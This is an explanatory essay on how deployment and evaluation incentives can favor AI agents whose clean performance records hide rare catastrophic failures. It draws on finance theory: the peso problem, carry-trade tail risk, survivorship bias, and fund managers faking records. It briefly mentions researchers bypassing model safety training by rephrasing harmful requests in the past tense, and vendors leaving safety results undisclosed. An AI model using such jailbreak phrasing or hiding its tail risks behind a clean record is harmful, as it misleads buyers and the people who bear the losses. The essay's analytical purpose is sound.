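# Deployment incentives that favor AI systems with hidden tail risk

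## What is hidden tail risk, and how does a good record conceal it?

Hidden tail risk is exposure to a rare, very large loss that has not yet appeared in the results. Bankers and insurers have long known about this problem. It now arises with artificial intelligence because organizations hand whole jobs to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision), and the obvious way to choose between two agents is to compare their past results. An agent that slightly outperforms its rival nearly every month, but on rare occasions does something ruinous, can win that comparison for years.

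Suppose a firm is choosing between two AI agents to handle its supplier payments. Agent S saves the firm $100,000 a month. Agent T saves $120,000 a month, but each month it also has a 1% chance, independent of other months, of causing a $5 million loss, for example by paying a long run of forged invoices.

Agent S is clearly the better choice. A 1% chance each month of losing $5 million costs $50,000 a month on average, so T is worth $70,000 a month and S is worth $100,000. Over a year, T earns $360,000 less on average. This conclusion doesn't depend on risk aversion. A firm rich enough to hardly notice losing $5 million should still pick S, and a firm that the loss would bankrupt has even more reason to.

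But the firm sees each year's actual results, not the expected value. In a year without a loss, T saves $1.44 million and S saves $1.2 million, so T looks $240,000 better. The chance of such a year is 0.99^12, or about 89%, and the chance of two in a row is about 79%. The first loss takes 100 months to arrive on average, more than eight years, and until then a manager who chose T has only good results to report. When the loss arrives, it wipes out 250 months of T's $20,000 monthly advantage.

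The mean, or expected value, of a choice is the average of all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The average of a record is the sum of the monthly results that actually occurred, divided by the number of months. The two are close only when the record is long enough to include rare outcomes in roughly their true proportion. When a possible rare event is missing from the sample, economists call the resulting mistake a peso problem. The tail is the set of rare and extreme outcomes at the edge of the range, and a tail event is a rare outcome with a very large loss. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, which for Agent T is $50,000 a month. Observed performance means the results recorded so far in tests, pilots or use. A clean record is one in which no tail event has yet occurred, even if it includes frequent small errors, such as Agent T misfiling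 an invoice every afternoon.

### The Taleb distribution

Agent T's results follow what finance calls a Taleb distribution, which mixes many small profits with occasional large losses. The economist John Kay uses the term, after the writer and trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers* (Kay, 2003). His example is the drivers he met in France, who kept tailgating and overtaking on the inside. A driver who does this gains a minute or two on almost every trip but eventually crashes.

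Kay observes that people treat the crash as a misfortune unrelated to the minutes saved, just as accountants list a huge loss as an "exceptional item" and do not set it against ordinary profits. If gains and losses are recorded separately, the activity always looks profitable. Kay's business example is the Lloyd's insurance market, where some underwriters insured other syndicates against losses of unprecedented size. They defended this business by citing year after year of premium income without a claim. The record was accurate, but it was no evidence that the business was sound, because the policies paid out only in a disaster that had not yet happened.

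Kay's *Tailgaters blight markets and motorways* describes the same thing in more academic terms, as a strategy of writing options that are far "out of the money". The seller of such an option collects a fee today and promises to pay if prices move past some distant level. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, built an imaginary fund on this idea and named it Capital Decimation Partners. The economics blog Econbrowser recounts that the fund sold put options, which oblige the seller to pay when prices fall far enough. Between 1992 and 1999 it would have gained every year and turned $100 million into $2.7 billion, while the same money in the S&P 500 share index would have grown to $367 million. An investor who saw only those eight annual results would have thought the fund's manager was a genius.

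A Taleb distribution is not a bad bet by definition, though Kay's examples tend to conflate the two. An insurer who sells earthquake cover at a high enough premium has the same pattern of results and a good business. The bet is good if the small gains add up to more than the expected loss. Agent T stops being the better choice when the monthly chance of the $5 million loss reaches 0.4%, because 0.4% of $5 million is the extra $20,000 that T saves. If the true chance were 0.3%, T would be worth $105,000 a month and the firm should buy it. But a year without the loss produces exactly the same financial results whether the chance is below 0.4% or above it.

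### Why the usual measures miss the tail

The firm could not do better by looking harder at its usual numbers, because they summarize what has already happened.

On a clean record, T's average is $120,000 a month, which is too high by $50,000, the expected monthly loss. Agent T is an extreme case, since 99 months in 100 are better than its true mean, but the effect is general. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, calculate it for smoother distributions with a long tail of losses. When losses follow the "eighty-twenty" pattern, in which a small share of cases accounts for most of the total, more than 90% of observations are better than the true mean. For a milder skewed distribution, the figure is 69%. A short record drawn at random from such a process will therefore usually make it look better than it is, even if nobody has tampered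 with the record.

Accuracy rates do worse, because they leave out the size of the failure. Suppose Agent T handles 10,000 invoices a month and a single bad decision causes the $5 million loss. Such a decision then occurs about once in a million tasks. Even in the month of the disaster, it lowers T's accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current tests of AI agents for the same reason, since a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of someone's files. The paper's safety measure multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, as in a calculation of expected loss. The paper leaves this measure out of its overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99%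 of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

This is a clear improvement, but a limited one. The probability in the formula still comes from recorded runs, and if the catastrophic action never occurred in those runs, the estimate is zero and so is the product. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a related point with the same limit, arguing that a safety researcher learns less from a score of 99.9% than from the 0.1% of cases that failed. That is good advice when the dangerous failure is among the 0.1%, but a clean record contains no such failure to study.

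Volatility, the usual measure of risk in finance, is how far results swing around their average, and it is especially misleading here. Agent T's clean record shows $120,000 every month, so its observed volatility is zero. Its true standard deviation, the common measure of volatility, is about $497,000 a month. Anyone who compared the two agents by the volatility of their records would judge them equally safe.

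Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, warned that standard risk-management tools do not capture many of the risks that hedge funds run. One such tool is Value-at-Risk, the loss that a position should exceed only with some small stated probability. At the 5% level, Value-at-Risk for Agent T shows no loss, only a gain of $120,000. Even an analyst who knew every true probability in the example would get this result, because the loss occurs only in the worst 1% of months and the measure reports only the result at the cutoff for the worst 5%.

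### From model to deployment

Agents S and T are tidy inventions with one firm looking at them. A real AI purchase passes through several hands.

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn inputs into outputs such as text or decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other parts. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An AI agent is a system that can also use tools and take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as sending a payment as well as drafting the order, with little or no human oversight.

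The developer trains the model and decides what data goes into it and what tests it must pass before release. The vendor supplies the finished agent and decides what it can do and what to tell customers about it. The developer and vendor are often different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). The buyer is the organization that chooses and uses the agent. Within that organization, a manager usually compares the candidates, reads the results and recommends an agent.

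Those results come from evaluations, pilots and deployment. An evaluation is a systematic test of what a system can do and how it behaves, before or after it goes into use. A pilot is a limited trial at the buyer, often with the agent kept away from anything it could badly damage. Deployment means putting the system into operational use, where its mistakes have their full effect. Outside evaluators may also test the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the test environments and grading methods to the agents' developers, while third parties independently check, under realistic conditions, that the agents meet the criteria for deployment. An outside evaluator does not normally decide whether anyone buys the agent, and the buyer or a regulator decides how much weight its findings carry.

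Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could set minimum standards of consistency and safety for moving an agent from pilot to production. This rule is sensible, but a short pilot is unlikely to include a tail event. Agent T would complete a three-month pilot without a loss 97% of the time.

### Who knows about the tail, and who pays for it

Suppose Agent T goes on sale. Its record can fail to show its tail risk in three different situations, and a fix for one may not work for another.

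The tail risk may be unknown to everyone involved. The developer and the vendor ran tests and the buyer held a pilot, but none of these turned up the failure with the forged invoices. Bengio and colleagues state that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way in which a general-purpose system will fail, because people put such systems to too many uses. They give the example of researchers who got around models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Few testers would have thought to try that. Nobody is cheating in such a case, and a vendor required to disclose what it knows would honestly have nothing to report. The risk will be discovered only if someone looks for it or it causes a loss.

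Alternatively, the vendor may know about the tail risk when the buyer does not. Taleb and Sandis compare this to a builder who cuts corners in the foundation, where the client and the inspector are least likely to notice. A buyer who knew about Agent T's tail risk would value the agent at $70,000 a month, while a buyer who did not would value it at $120,000, so the vendor could charge up to $50,000 a month more by keeping quiet.

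It is hard to say how often AI vendors are in that position. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in, and only four of its 30 agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. These gaps are suggestive, but a buyer can't tell from an empty entry whether the vendor withheld a bad result or never ran the test, in which case the vendor knows no more than the buyer.

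In the remaining situation, the vendor and the buyer both know about the risk, but the loss falls on someone else. Suppose Agent T's rare failure leaks the bank details of the firm's suppliers, and the suppliers bear the whole $5 million loss. T then really is worth $120,000 a month to the firm. The vendor and buyer have an extra $20,000 a month to share, while the suppliers carry an expected loss of $50,000 that appears in neither company's accounts. Giving the buyer more information would change nothing, and the buyer won't press for a better contract because the existing one suits both parties.

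Bengio and colleagues describe this as a typical market failure, and say companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who is exposed to AI risks. Over three rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are opinions about a wide range of dangers, not a measure of actual losses, but the experts describe the same gap that exists between the firm and its suppliers.

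The three situations can also overlap. Taleb and Sandis point out that both sides of a bargain may be unable to estimate the probability of a tail event, but the one who takes the risk still knows which tail events will not hurt him. A vendor may not know how large the tail risk is, for example, but still know that it won't have to pay for the losses.

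## What can be learned from a record in which the disaster has not happened?

For more than twenty years, Mexico kept the peso at a fixed rate against the US dollar. In the 1970s Mexican banks were paying much higher interest than American ones. As long as the fixed rate held, an investor could change dollars into pesos, collect the higher interest and change the money back at the same rate. This earned more than keeping the money in dollars, apparently without extra risk.

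The economist Milton Friedman, who is usually credited with the term "peso problem", thought Mexican interest rates were higher than US rates because people worried that Mexico would devalue. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. A depositor who had seen a 10% chance of such a fall each year would have needed about five percentage points of extra interest to break even. In every year without a devaluation, that depositor would have seemed to earn the extra interest without taking any risk.

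The depositor in this example has made no mistake, but an economist would be wrong to conclude from the years before 1976 alone that the market is giving money away. Prices that allow for an extreme but unlikely outcome can make a market look flawed when it isn't (Philadelphia Fed, 2000).

Kenneth Rogoff, then at MIT, analyzed the effect in an unpublished manuscript in 1977. *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets* (Krasker, 1980) was the first published treatment. In a forward market, people agree today on the rate at which they will exchange currencies later. If the market is efficient, those rates should be right on average, and economists tested for efficiency by checking whether they were. Krasker showed that this test can fail when there is a small chance of an event that would greatly change the exchange rate. His example was the market between the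 German mark and the British pound during Germany's hyperinflation. Earlier researchers had judged that market inefficient, but Krasker reached the opposite conclusion using an alternative test.

*Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (1989) builds a simple model of such a market, in which traders use all their information correctly but their forecast errors still seem predictable rather than unlucky. Someone who studied those errors would wonder why the traders never learned.

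### The size of the error

Suppose a system gains *g* in every period and also loses *L* with probability *p*. Its true mean is *g* − *pL*. A clean record contains only the gains, so its average is *g*, and anyone who takes that average for the true mean is too optimistic by

*g* − (*g* − *pL*) = *pL*.

While Agent T's record is clean, its monthly average is too high by $50,000, the expected monthly loss from the disaster. This error is the same after three clean months as after sixty. Only the chance of still having a clean record changes, falling to 55% by sixty months.

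An average can be accurate if it covers enough firms. If a thousand firms used Agent T for a year and pooled their results, the average would be close to the true $70,000 a month, but no single firm's own average would be near that figure. About 886 firms would have no losses and would average $120,000 a month. Most of the rest would have one loss and would average about minus $297,000.

A firm with a clean year can't correct the error from its own results, because it needs both *p* and *L*. A long clean record makes a high *p* less plausible, to a degree that depends on sample size (discussed later), but it contains no information about *L*. Agent T's first year would look the same if the forged invoices came to $50 million.

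### When more data does not help

The formula assumes that the loss is equally likely every month, but sometimes the danger is a lasting change in conditions. *Peso Problems*, a paper on asset pricing, defines a peso problem broadly enough to include this case. Under its definition, people know that the pattern of future shocks may shift abruptly, and they factor this into their expectations before any shift occurs.

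Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, analyzed such a case in American interest rates. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve switched from targeting interest rates to targeting a measure of bank reserves, and let rates move widely. The one-month rate on dollar deposits averaged 15.3% over the next three years, up from 7.6% in the mid-1970s. Traders doubted that the policy could survive its political unpopularity, and the Fed abandoned it in late 1982.

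Call the new policy regime 1, and the interest-rate targeting that traders expected to return regime 2. If traders put the probability of a switch at π, their forecast of a future interest rate is

(1 − π) × (rate expected under regime 1) + π × (rate expected under regime 2).

While regime 1 lasts, the actual rate equals, on average, the rate expected under regime 1, so the forecast is wrong by π times the difference between the two expected rates. Traders expected lower rates under regime 2, so their forecasts were too low as long as the switch didn't come, which reduced the return on a three-month deposit compared with three one-month deposits in a row. Lewis fitted the model to weekly data, could not reject it, and got plausible estimates of the probability of a switch. The formula for Agent T is a special case in which regime 2 lasts one month and pays $5 million less.

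Lewis notes that the bias disappears with enough observations that include regime 2. Lewis used weekly data because monthly data would have given too few observations over such a short period. But sampling more often would not have removed the bias, because even hourly data from those three years would have shown only how interest rates behave under regime 1.

The same holds for an AI agent. If forged invoices are equally likely to arrive in any month, ten clean years are evidence in Agent T's favor, since T would get through ten years without a loss only 30% of the time. But if the agent can be fooled only after the firm moves its suppliers to a new billing system, neither ten clean years nor a million correctly paid invoices on the old system are evidence about what will happen on the new one. A buyer should check whether a record includes the conditions that could cause the loss before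 considering how long it is.

Sometimes the event missing from one period has happened in another. Flood and Rose (1994), in *Fixes*, could measure the peso problem in the European Monetary System, which fixed exchange rates between European currencies, because governments had reset those rates many times. Lewis could estimate how interest rates behave under regime 2 because the Fed had targeted them before 1979 and did so again after 1982. The first firm to use an agent in a new kind of work has no such earlier period to consult.

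### The carry trade

Even when the event is missing from the record, we may be able to learn something about it from prices. The most careful attempt concerns the carry trade, a currency bet with the same structure as the Mexican deposits. An investor borrows in a currency with low interest, lends in one with high interest, and makes money unless the exchange rate moves too far against the investor. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) examines whether a missing event could explain why this bet has paid so well.

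A carry trade spread equally over as many as 20 currencies against the dollar earned 4.8% a year from February 1976 to July 2009. US shares earned 5.8% a year more than safe Treasury bills over the same period, but with much larger swings. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the safe rate by its standard deviation, was 0.91 for the carry trade and 0.37 for shares. Trading costs lowered the carry trade's ratio but left most of the profit. Ordinary risk didn't explain the profit. The payoffs had no significant correlation with the stock market or with consumption growth, and a standard model of investment returns predicted a profit of 0.19% a year.

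Burnside and colleagues constructed a version of the trade that could not lose much, to find out what kind of event might be missing from the record. When the investor agrees to sell a foreign currency at a future date, they also buy a call option, the right to buy that currency at a set price. If the currency soars, the investor buys it at that price and delivers it. When the investor has agreed to buy the currency instead, a put option limits the loss if the currency collapses. The options cost money, so the hedged trade earns less in quiet months, but the investor knows the largest possible loss in advance.

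They used option prices from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to compare the unhedged and hedged trades for six currencies between February 1987 and April 2009. The unhedged trade earned 2.96% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.48. The hedged trade earned 1.58%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.45. Hedging cost nearly half the profit, as one would expect if part of the profit was payment for taking a risk, but it is more surprising that about half the profit remained.

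The reason that matters lies in a condition that the payoffs of any such trade should satisfy:

(1 − *p*)E(*Mz*) + *pM′z′* = 0.

Here *p* is the monthly probability of the missing event, *z* is the payoff in an ordinary month, and *z′* is the negative payoff during the event. *M*, the stochastic discount factor, weights each payoff by how much an extra dollar is worth to investors at the time, so it is high when they are desperate for money and low when they are comfortable. *M′* is its value during the event, and E is the average over ordinary months. Entering the trade requires no money of one's own, so if the weighted gains were larger than the weighted losses, investors would keep entering it until the difference disappeared.

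Past results give an estimate of E(*Mz*), but *p*, *M′* and *z′* remain unknown. An enormous loss at an ordinary time would balance the equation, and so would a modest loss at a terrible time. The hedged trade makes it possible to tell these apart. It is exposed to the same event, so *p* and *M′* are the same, but its loss in that event is known from the option prices and averages 1.05% of the amount bet. Writing the equation once for each trade and dividing cancels *p* and *M′*, which leaves

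*z′* = (capped loss of the hedged trade) × E(*Mz*) / E(*Mz*ᴴ),

where *z*ᴴ is the hedged trade's payoff. The weighted payoffs were 0.29% a month without the hedge and 0.14% with it, so the missing loss is roughly twice the capped one, or about 2.2%. If the missing event had been a 20% loss, the hedged trade should have kept only about a nineteenth of the weighted profit.

A loss of 2.2% is not catastrophic, and the 20-currency version of the trade had lost 8.9% in March 1991 alone. Such a small loss can justify the profits only if it comes when investors value money very highly. How highly depends on *p*. Burnside and colleagues set it at 0.14% a month, or once in about 700 months, using other economists' estimates of how often countries suffer disastrous falls in consumption. At that value, the event had a 68% chance of being absent from their 268 months of data, and a dollar during the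 event is worth about 93 times as much as in ordinary months. If *p* is 1.1%, the chance of absence drops to 5% and a dollar during the event is worth about 12 times as much.

This result matters for Agent T because the calculation in dollars treats the $5 million loss as equally bad whenever it happens. Suppose the loss tends to happen when the firm is already short of cash, perhaps because forgers target companies in trouble. If each dollar lost then does three times the usual damage, the expected damage is $150,000 a month, which is more than the $120,000 that T saves. A much smaller loss could also outweigh T's savings if it came at a bad enough time.

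### Can a missing event explain any record?

An obvious objection is that someone can always invent a disaster just bad enough to account for whatever profit an investor has made. Burnside and colleagues admit that their method will always produce some values of *M′* and *z′* that fit the carry trade.

They look for the same event in another market. If a dollar would be worth much more to investors during the event, protection against a fall in share prices should be expensive too. From 1987 to 2009, an investor who borrowed at the Treasury-bill rate and bought the shares in the S&P 100 index would have earned 6.87% a year. An investor who also bought put options against every monthly fall would have lost 4.79% a year. The same calculation as before implies that shares would lose about 19% during the event and that a dollar would be worth about 68 times as much as usual. The estimate from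 the currency data was 93 times, and the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant.

The estimates from shares and currencies could have come out at 5 and 500, so comparing them was a real test, though a weak one. Their standard errors are 55 and 48 respectively, so the estimate from shares is compatible with almost any weight up to about 175. The claim that the missing loss is moderate has better support. A second set of option prices, from J.P. Morgan, puts the loss at 3.9% to 4.4%, about twice the original estimate but still smaller than losses the trade had already suffered. If several different events are possible, the result describes their average, and some could be far worse provided they are very unlikely.

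So a peso explanation is worth believing when evidence outside the record could have contradicted it. For currencies, option prices could have provided that evidence. A manager who rejects Agent T only because a disaster is conceivable has no such check, and could reject Agent S for the same reason, since S also has a clean record.

### The price of protection

Options made the carry trade's hidden tail risk visible because their sellers had to be paid to take it on. Insurance would do the same for Agent T. An insurer who knew the true odds would have to charge at least $50,000 a month to cover the $5 million loss. After paying that premium, T would save $70,000 every month, whether or not the loss occurred, and would look worse than S from the first month.

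The price of protection also allows a rough estimate of the odds. If an insurer charges $60,000 a month for $5 million of cover, it presumably puts the monthly chance of a loss at no more than 1.2%. It may think the chance is much lower, since the price also has to cover its costs and compensate it for paying out in bad times. As the carry trade shows, protection can be expensive because a loss is likely, because it would be large, or because it would come at a very bad time.

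The comparison with currencies does not fully hold for the firm that buys Agent T. Currency traders knew that a devaluation was possible, interest rates and option prices reflected what they knew, and they were paid for taking the risk. The peso problem was a problem for the economists who studied the record. The firm sees only the record, as the economists did, but it also bears the risk of loss, as the traders did.

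Nothing ensures that the firm is paid enough for the risk it takes. Competition among informed traders pushes the profit on a risky currency toward a level that compensates for the danger. But agent T's extra $20,000 a month is just what T happens to save, and it is less than half of the $50,000 expected loss. Buyers who don't know about the forged invoices won't demand a discount for them. AI buyers usually have no market where they can look up the price of protection, though insurance for AI might one day provide one.

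### Records of survivors

Without a price, the firm might ask other companies how Agent T has worked for them. Asking enough companies should turn up the rare loss, but the easiest companies to find are those still using the agent, so the firm may miss those that stopped using it after a loss.

If each of the thousand firms drops Agent T after its first loss, about 786 will still be using it after two years. Each of these has a clean record and has saved $120,000 a month, for a combined advantage over Agent S of about $377 million. The other 214 have together lost more than $1 billion, but a survey of current users would miss them all. This differs from a peso problem, in which the event has not yet happened to anyone in the sample, because here the losses have occurred and the sample excludes the firms that suffered them.

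This is survivorship bias, and the classic analysis of it in finance is *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995). The paper points out that studies of investment returns usually include only investments that lasted long enough to be studied. *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) describes the paper's model, in which prices wander at random around a trend and a market disappears from the data if its price ever falls to a certain floor. Calm markets rarely get near the floor, so their records are close to the truth, but volatile markets often hit it, and those that remain are mostly the ones that happened to go up. Brown and colleagues found that this creates a false link between risk and return among the survivors. The riskier investments seem to have paid better, even if the risk earned nothing. Agent T's remaining customers would see the same pattern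 when they compared their results with those of Agent S's customers.

Survivors also tend to look resilient because, as Goetzmann explains, a series that drifts to an extreme is less likely to survive than one that comes back from a setback. A buyer may hear from ten companies that the agent made some alarming mistakes early on but that such mistakes then became rare. Companies where the mistakes continued have probably stopped using it.

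The effect can be large in real data. Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion studied stock markets in developing countries, many of which had attracted foreign investors long before, lost their attention and then re-emerged. For 11 markets with earlier data, annual returns averaged 1.3% before the market re-emerged and 23.7% afterward. Goetzmann acknowledges that some of that gap may reflect real improvement in those economies. In a broader study of 39 countries, inflation-adjusted share prices in the United States rose by 4.3% a year between 1921 and 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Forecasts based on American history alone are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

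*Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Li and Xu, 2002) disputes that the bias matters this much for the United States. It derives the relationship between a market's chance of surviving and the size of the bias, and argues that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of failure. This argument is strong for stock markets, where shareholders can lose no more than they put in, but much weaker for AI agents. Agent T has only a 1% chance of failing in a given month, but one failure costs more than 40 times what the agent saves in that month, so even a small chance of failure produces a large bias.

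Stambaugh argues in *Inference about Survivors* that the usual adjustments for survivorship discount survivors' records too heavily, unless all the investments, surviving and failed, are assumed to have had the same expected return. An investor can learn little about the survivors from failed investments that had nothing in common with them, but should discount the survivors' records more heavily the more the investments have in common. AI agents often have much in common, since nearly all the products in the 2025 survey of agents relied on the same three families of models. If one vendor's agent has paid a series of forged invoices, a buyer should have less confidence in a rival agent built on the same model, even if the rival has never paid one.

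## Why does pay for observed results attract hidden tail risk?

Agent T's clean record misleads the firm without anyone intending it. Once someone's income depends on the record, they may mislead the firm on purpose, because even a person with no skill can build a record like Agent T's and collect the rewards until the tail event arrives. Finance has a precise theory of how this works and decades of data to test it on. Banks and investors have long paid risk takers, the people who choose which risks to run, according to observed performance.

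Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, usually charge "two and twenty". Each year the manager takes 2% of the fund's money, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark such as the yield on government bonds. After a losing year the manager gets no 20% share but pays nothing toward the loss.

### A fund manager with no skill

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager, Oz, who has no talent for picking investments. Oz raises $100 million, promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points, charges a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, and plans to run the fund for five years.

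At the start of the year, Oz sells binary calls. Each pays its holder $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year, and nothing if it doesn't. Oz picks an event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. A fair price for each call is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000.

Oz borrows nothing, so the fund must hold enough money to pay out on every bet it sells. It has the original $100 million plus $100,000 from each sale. If Oz sells *c* bets, then in millions of dollars

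*c* = 100 + 0.1*c*,

which makes *c* about 111. Oz puts the whole $111 million into Treasury bills that yield 4% and waits.

The event has a 90% chance of not happening, in which case Oz owes the bettors nothing and the fund holds $115.5 million, a gross return of 15.5%. If the event does happen, the bettors collect $111 million and the investors keep only the $4.5 million of interest. Foster and Young remark that Oz might then close the fund and could open another the next year under a different name.

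In a good year Oz takes a 2% management fee and a 2.3% incentive fee, which is a fifth of the 11.5 points above the bond yield. The fund still grows by 11.2% after fees, so Oz has more money to bet the next year. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%, and in that case nobody discovers the risk. Oz's expected fees over the five years total more than $19 million. They stay nearly constant from year to year because the growth of a surviving fund almost exactly offsets the 10% chance of a collapse (0.9 × 1.112 = 1.0008).

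The investors get very little for their fees. Averaged over both outcomes, the fund earns about 4.4% in its first year before fees, and the fees take about 4.1 points of that. The investors could have bought the Treasury bills themselves and kept the full 4%.

### Any good record can be copied

Oz's numbers are only one case of a general theorem. Suppose a benchmark investment multiplies money by *y* in a given year, and a skilled manager multiplies it by *x* times *y*. An *x* of 1.10 means that the manager beats the benchmark by 10%. An unskilled manager's average *x* is exactly 1. Foster and Young prove that the unskilled manager can still produce any series of excess returns *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ᴛ, all at least 1, with probability

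1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ᴛ).

The proof takes one year at a time. The fund starts the year with an amount *w*, and the manager wants to beat the benchmark by a factor of *x*. The manager sells bets that win with probability 1 − 1/*x*. Each bet pays whatever one dollar in the benchmark has grown to by the end of the year, so its fair price is 1 − 1/*x* dollars. The manager puts everything into the benchmark, including the money from the bets. To cover *c* bets, the fund needs

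*c* = *w* + (1 − 1/*x*)*c*,

which gives *c* = *xw*. If the bets lose, which happens with probability 1/*x*, the manager keeps everything, and the fund is *x* times as large as it would have been in the benchmark alone. If the bets win, the bettors take the whole fund. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival together gives the formula.

A manager who wants to fake a record of beating the benchmark by 10% a year for five years has a 1/1.1^5, or 62%, chance of succeeding. (Oz's *x* is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so Oz's chance is 59%.) Modest records are easier to fake. The chance is 74% for 3% a year over ten years, but only 3% for 20% a year over twenty years. Investors therefore have almost no protection against managers who fake modestly good records, though they have some against those who fake spectacular ones.

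More frequent reports would not help. If the manager had to report daily, each day's excess return would be tiny and very easy to copy, and the chance of getting through the whole period would not change.

Suppose a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years earns a total fee of *M*. By the same theorem, an unskilled imitator earns *M* with probability 74%, or at least 0.74*M* on average. The imitator's investors also have only 74% as much money on average, before fees. So relative to the returns they actually deliver, imitators earn at least as much as the managers they imitate.

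Pay for observed results can attract hidden tail risk even when no one is dishonest. Foster and Young distinguish the con artist, who knows the returns are fake, from the unskilled manager who sincerely believes in them, and point out that investors lose either way. The sincere manager may be harder to catch because there is no lie to discover.

It takes too long to learn from a manager's results whether the manager is talented. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or an imitator. The manager then beats the market by 8% every year. A talented manager would always do this, while an imitator would do it with probability 1/1.08, or about 93%, each year. The investor would need to see about 38 successful years in a row to be 95% sure that the manager is talented.

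Foster and Young doubt that real managers use anything as transparent as Oz's bets. Lo's imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, is closer to practice. It sold put options that lasted at most three months and paid the buyer if the S&P 500 fell by more than about 7% in that time. The fund lost money in only six of 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, about twice that of the index.

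The fund lost nearly a third of its value in August and September 1998, when Russia's default frightened investors around the world. It more than made up the loss by the end of November and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken the recovery as proof that the manager was good under pressure, but the manager had just kept selling options and the market had recovered.

### Paying later and taking money back

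The obvious response is to make pay depend on later results, either by paying part of a reward later (deferral) or by taking back a reward already paid if losses appear (a clawback). Both address a real defect, since Oz keeps the first year's fees even if the fund collapses in the second.

Foster and Young argue that such measures bring the manager's interests closer to the investors' but don't let investors identify which managers are skilled. Noe and Young show that deferring pay for the typical three to five years changes little. In their example, a trader named McCoy manages $500 million for a bank and gets 20% of any gain above the market. McCoy sells options that have a 5% chance each year of wiping out the fund. If that doesn't happen, the fund beats the market by 5% that year and McCoy earns a $5 million bonus.

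Suppose the bank pays nothing until five years have passed. McCoy has a 77% chance of avoiding a disaster for that long. By then the yearly gains have compounded to about 28%, and the bonus is about $28 million, compared with a total of $25 million for five separate yearly bonuses. Allowing for the chance of disaster, McCoy's expected pay is about $21 million under either arrangement, so the delay doesn't make the gamble worth less.

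A clawback works much like deferral if the bank can recover the money, and less well if McCoy has spent it. Some investment banks have proposed paying bonuses in contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. Noe and Young answer that investors demand a higher interest rate on these bonds when the bank is riskier. The extra interest makes up for the extra chance of loss, so the bonds don't discourage risk.

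Foster and Young show that forcing managers to invest their own money in the fund would do little to deter imitators, even if managers couldn't cancel out the exposure with private trades, as they often can. The imitator's bets are fairly priced, so the imitator's own stake loses nothing on average. The fees from everyone else's money are still pure gain, so only a dislike of risk would hold the imitator back.

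The remaining option is to penalize managers for failure. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million for five years and loses it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 10% a year could have earned an extra $6.1 million by investing the deposit privately, so she will accept the contract only if the fee exceeds that amount. An imitator has a 62% chance of earning the same fee and a 38% chance of losing the deposit, so he also breaks even at a fee of $6.1 million. Changing the size of the deposit moves both thresholds together, so any penalty that drives away imitators will also drive away skilled managers.

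The theorem assumes that imitators don't mind risk. Most people would hesitate to stake their savings on a 62% chance, so real penalties should deter more imitators than the theorem implies. It also assumes that the penalty is money the skilled manager could have invested. But a skilled manager who expects never to collapse gives up nothing by accepting the threat of prison or a ban from the industry. Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties are effective. But honest managers are sometimes unlucky, so a penalty severe enough to frighten Oz would frighten them too.

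### Why investors need to see the positions

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. No pay scheme based only on past returns can separate the skilled from the unskilled, because the imitator's record is identical to the skilled manager's until the collapse, and a contract that depends only on the record has to pay them the same. Their assets and liabilities do differ. Anyone who saw Oz's books would find 111 bets against a market rally and nothing else notable.

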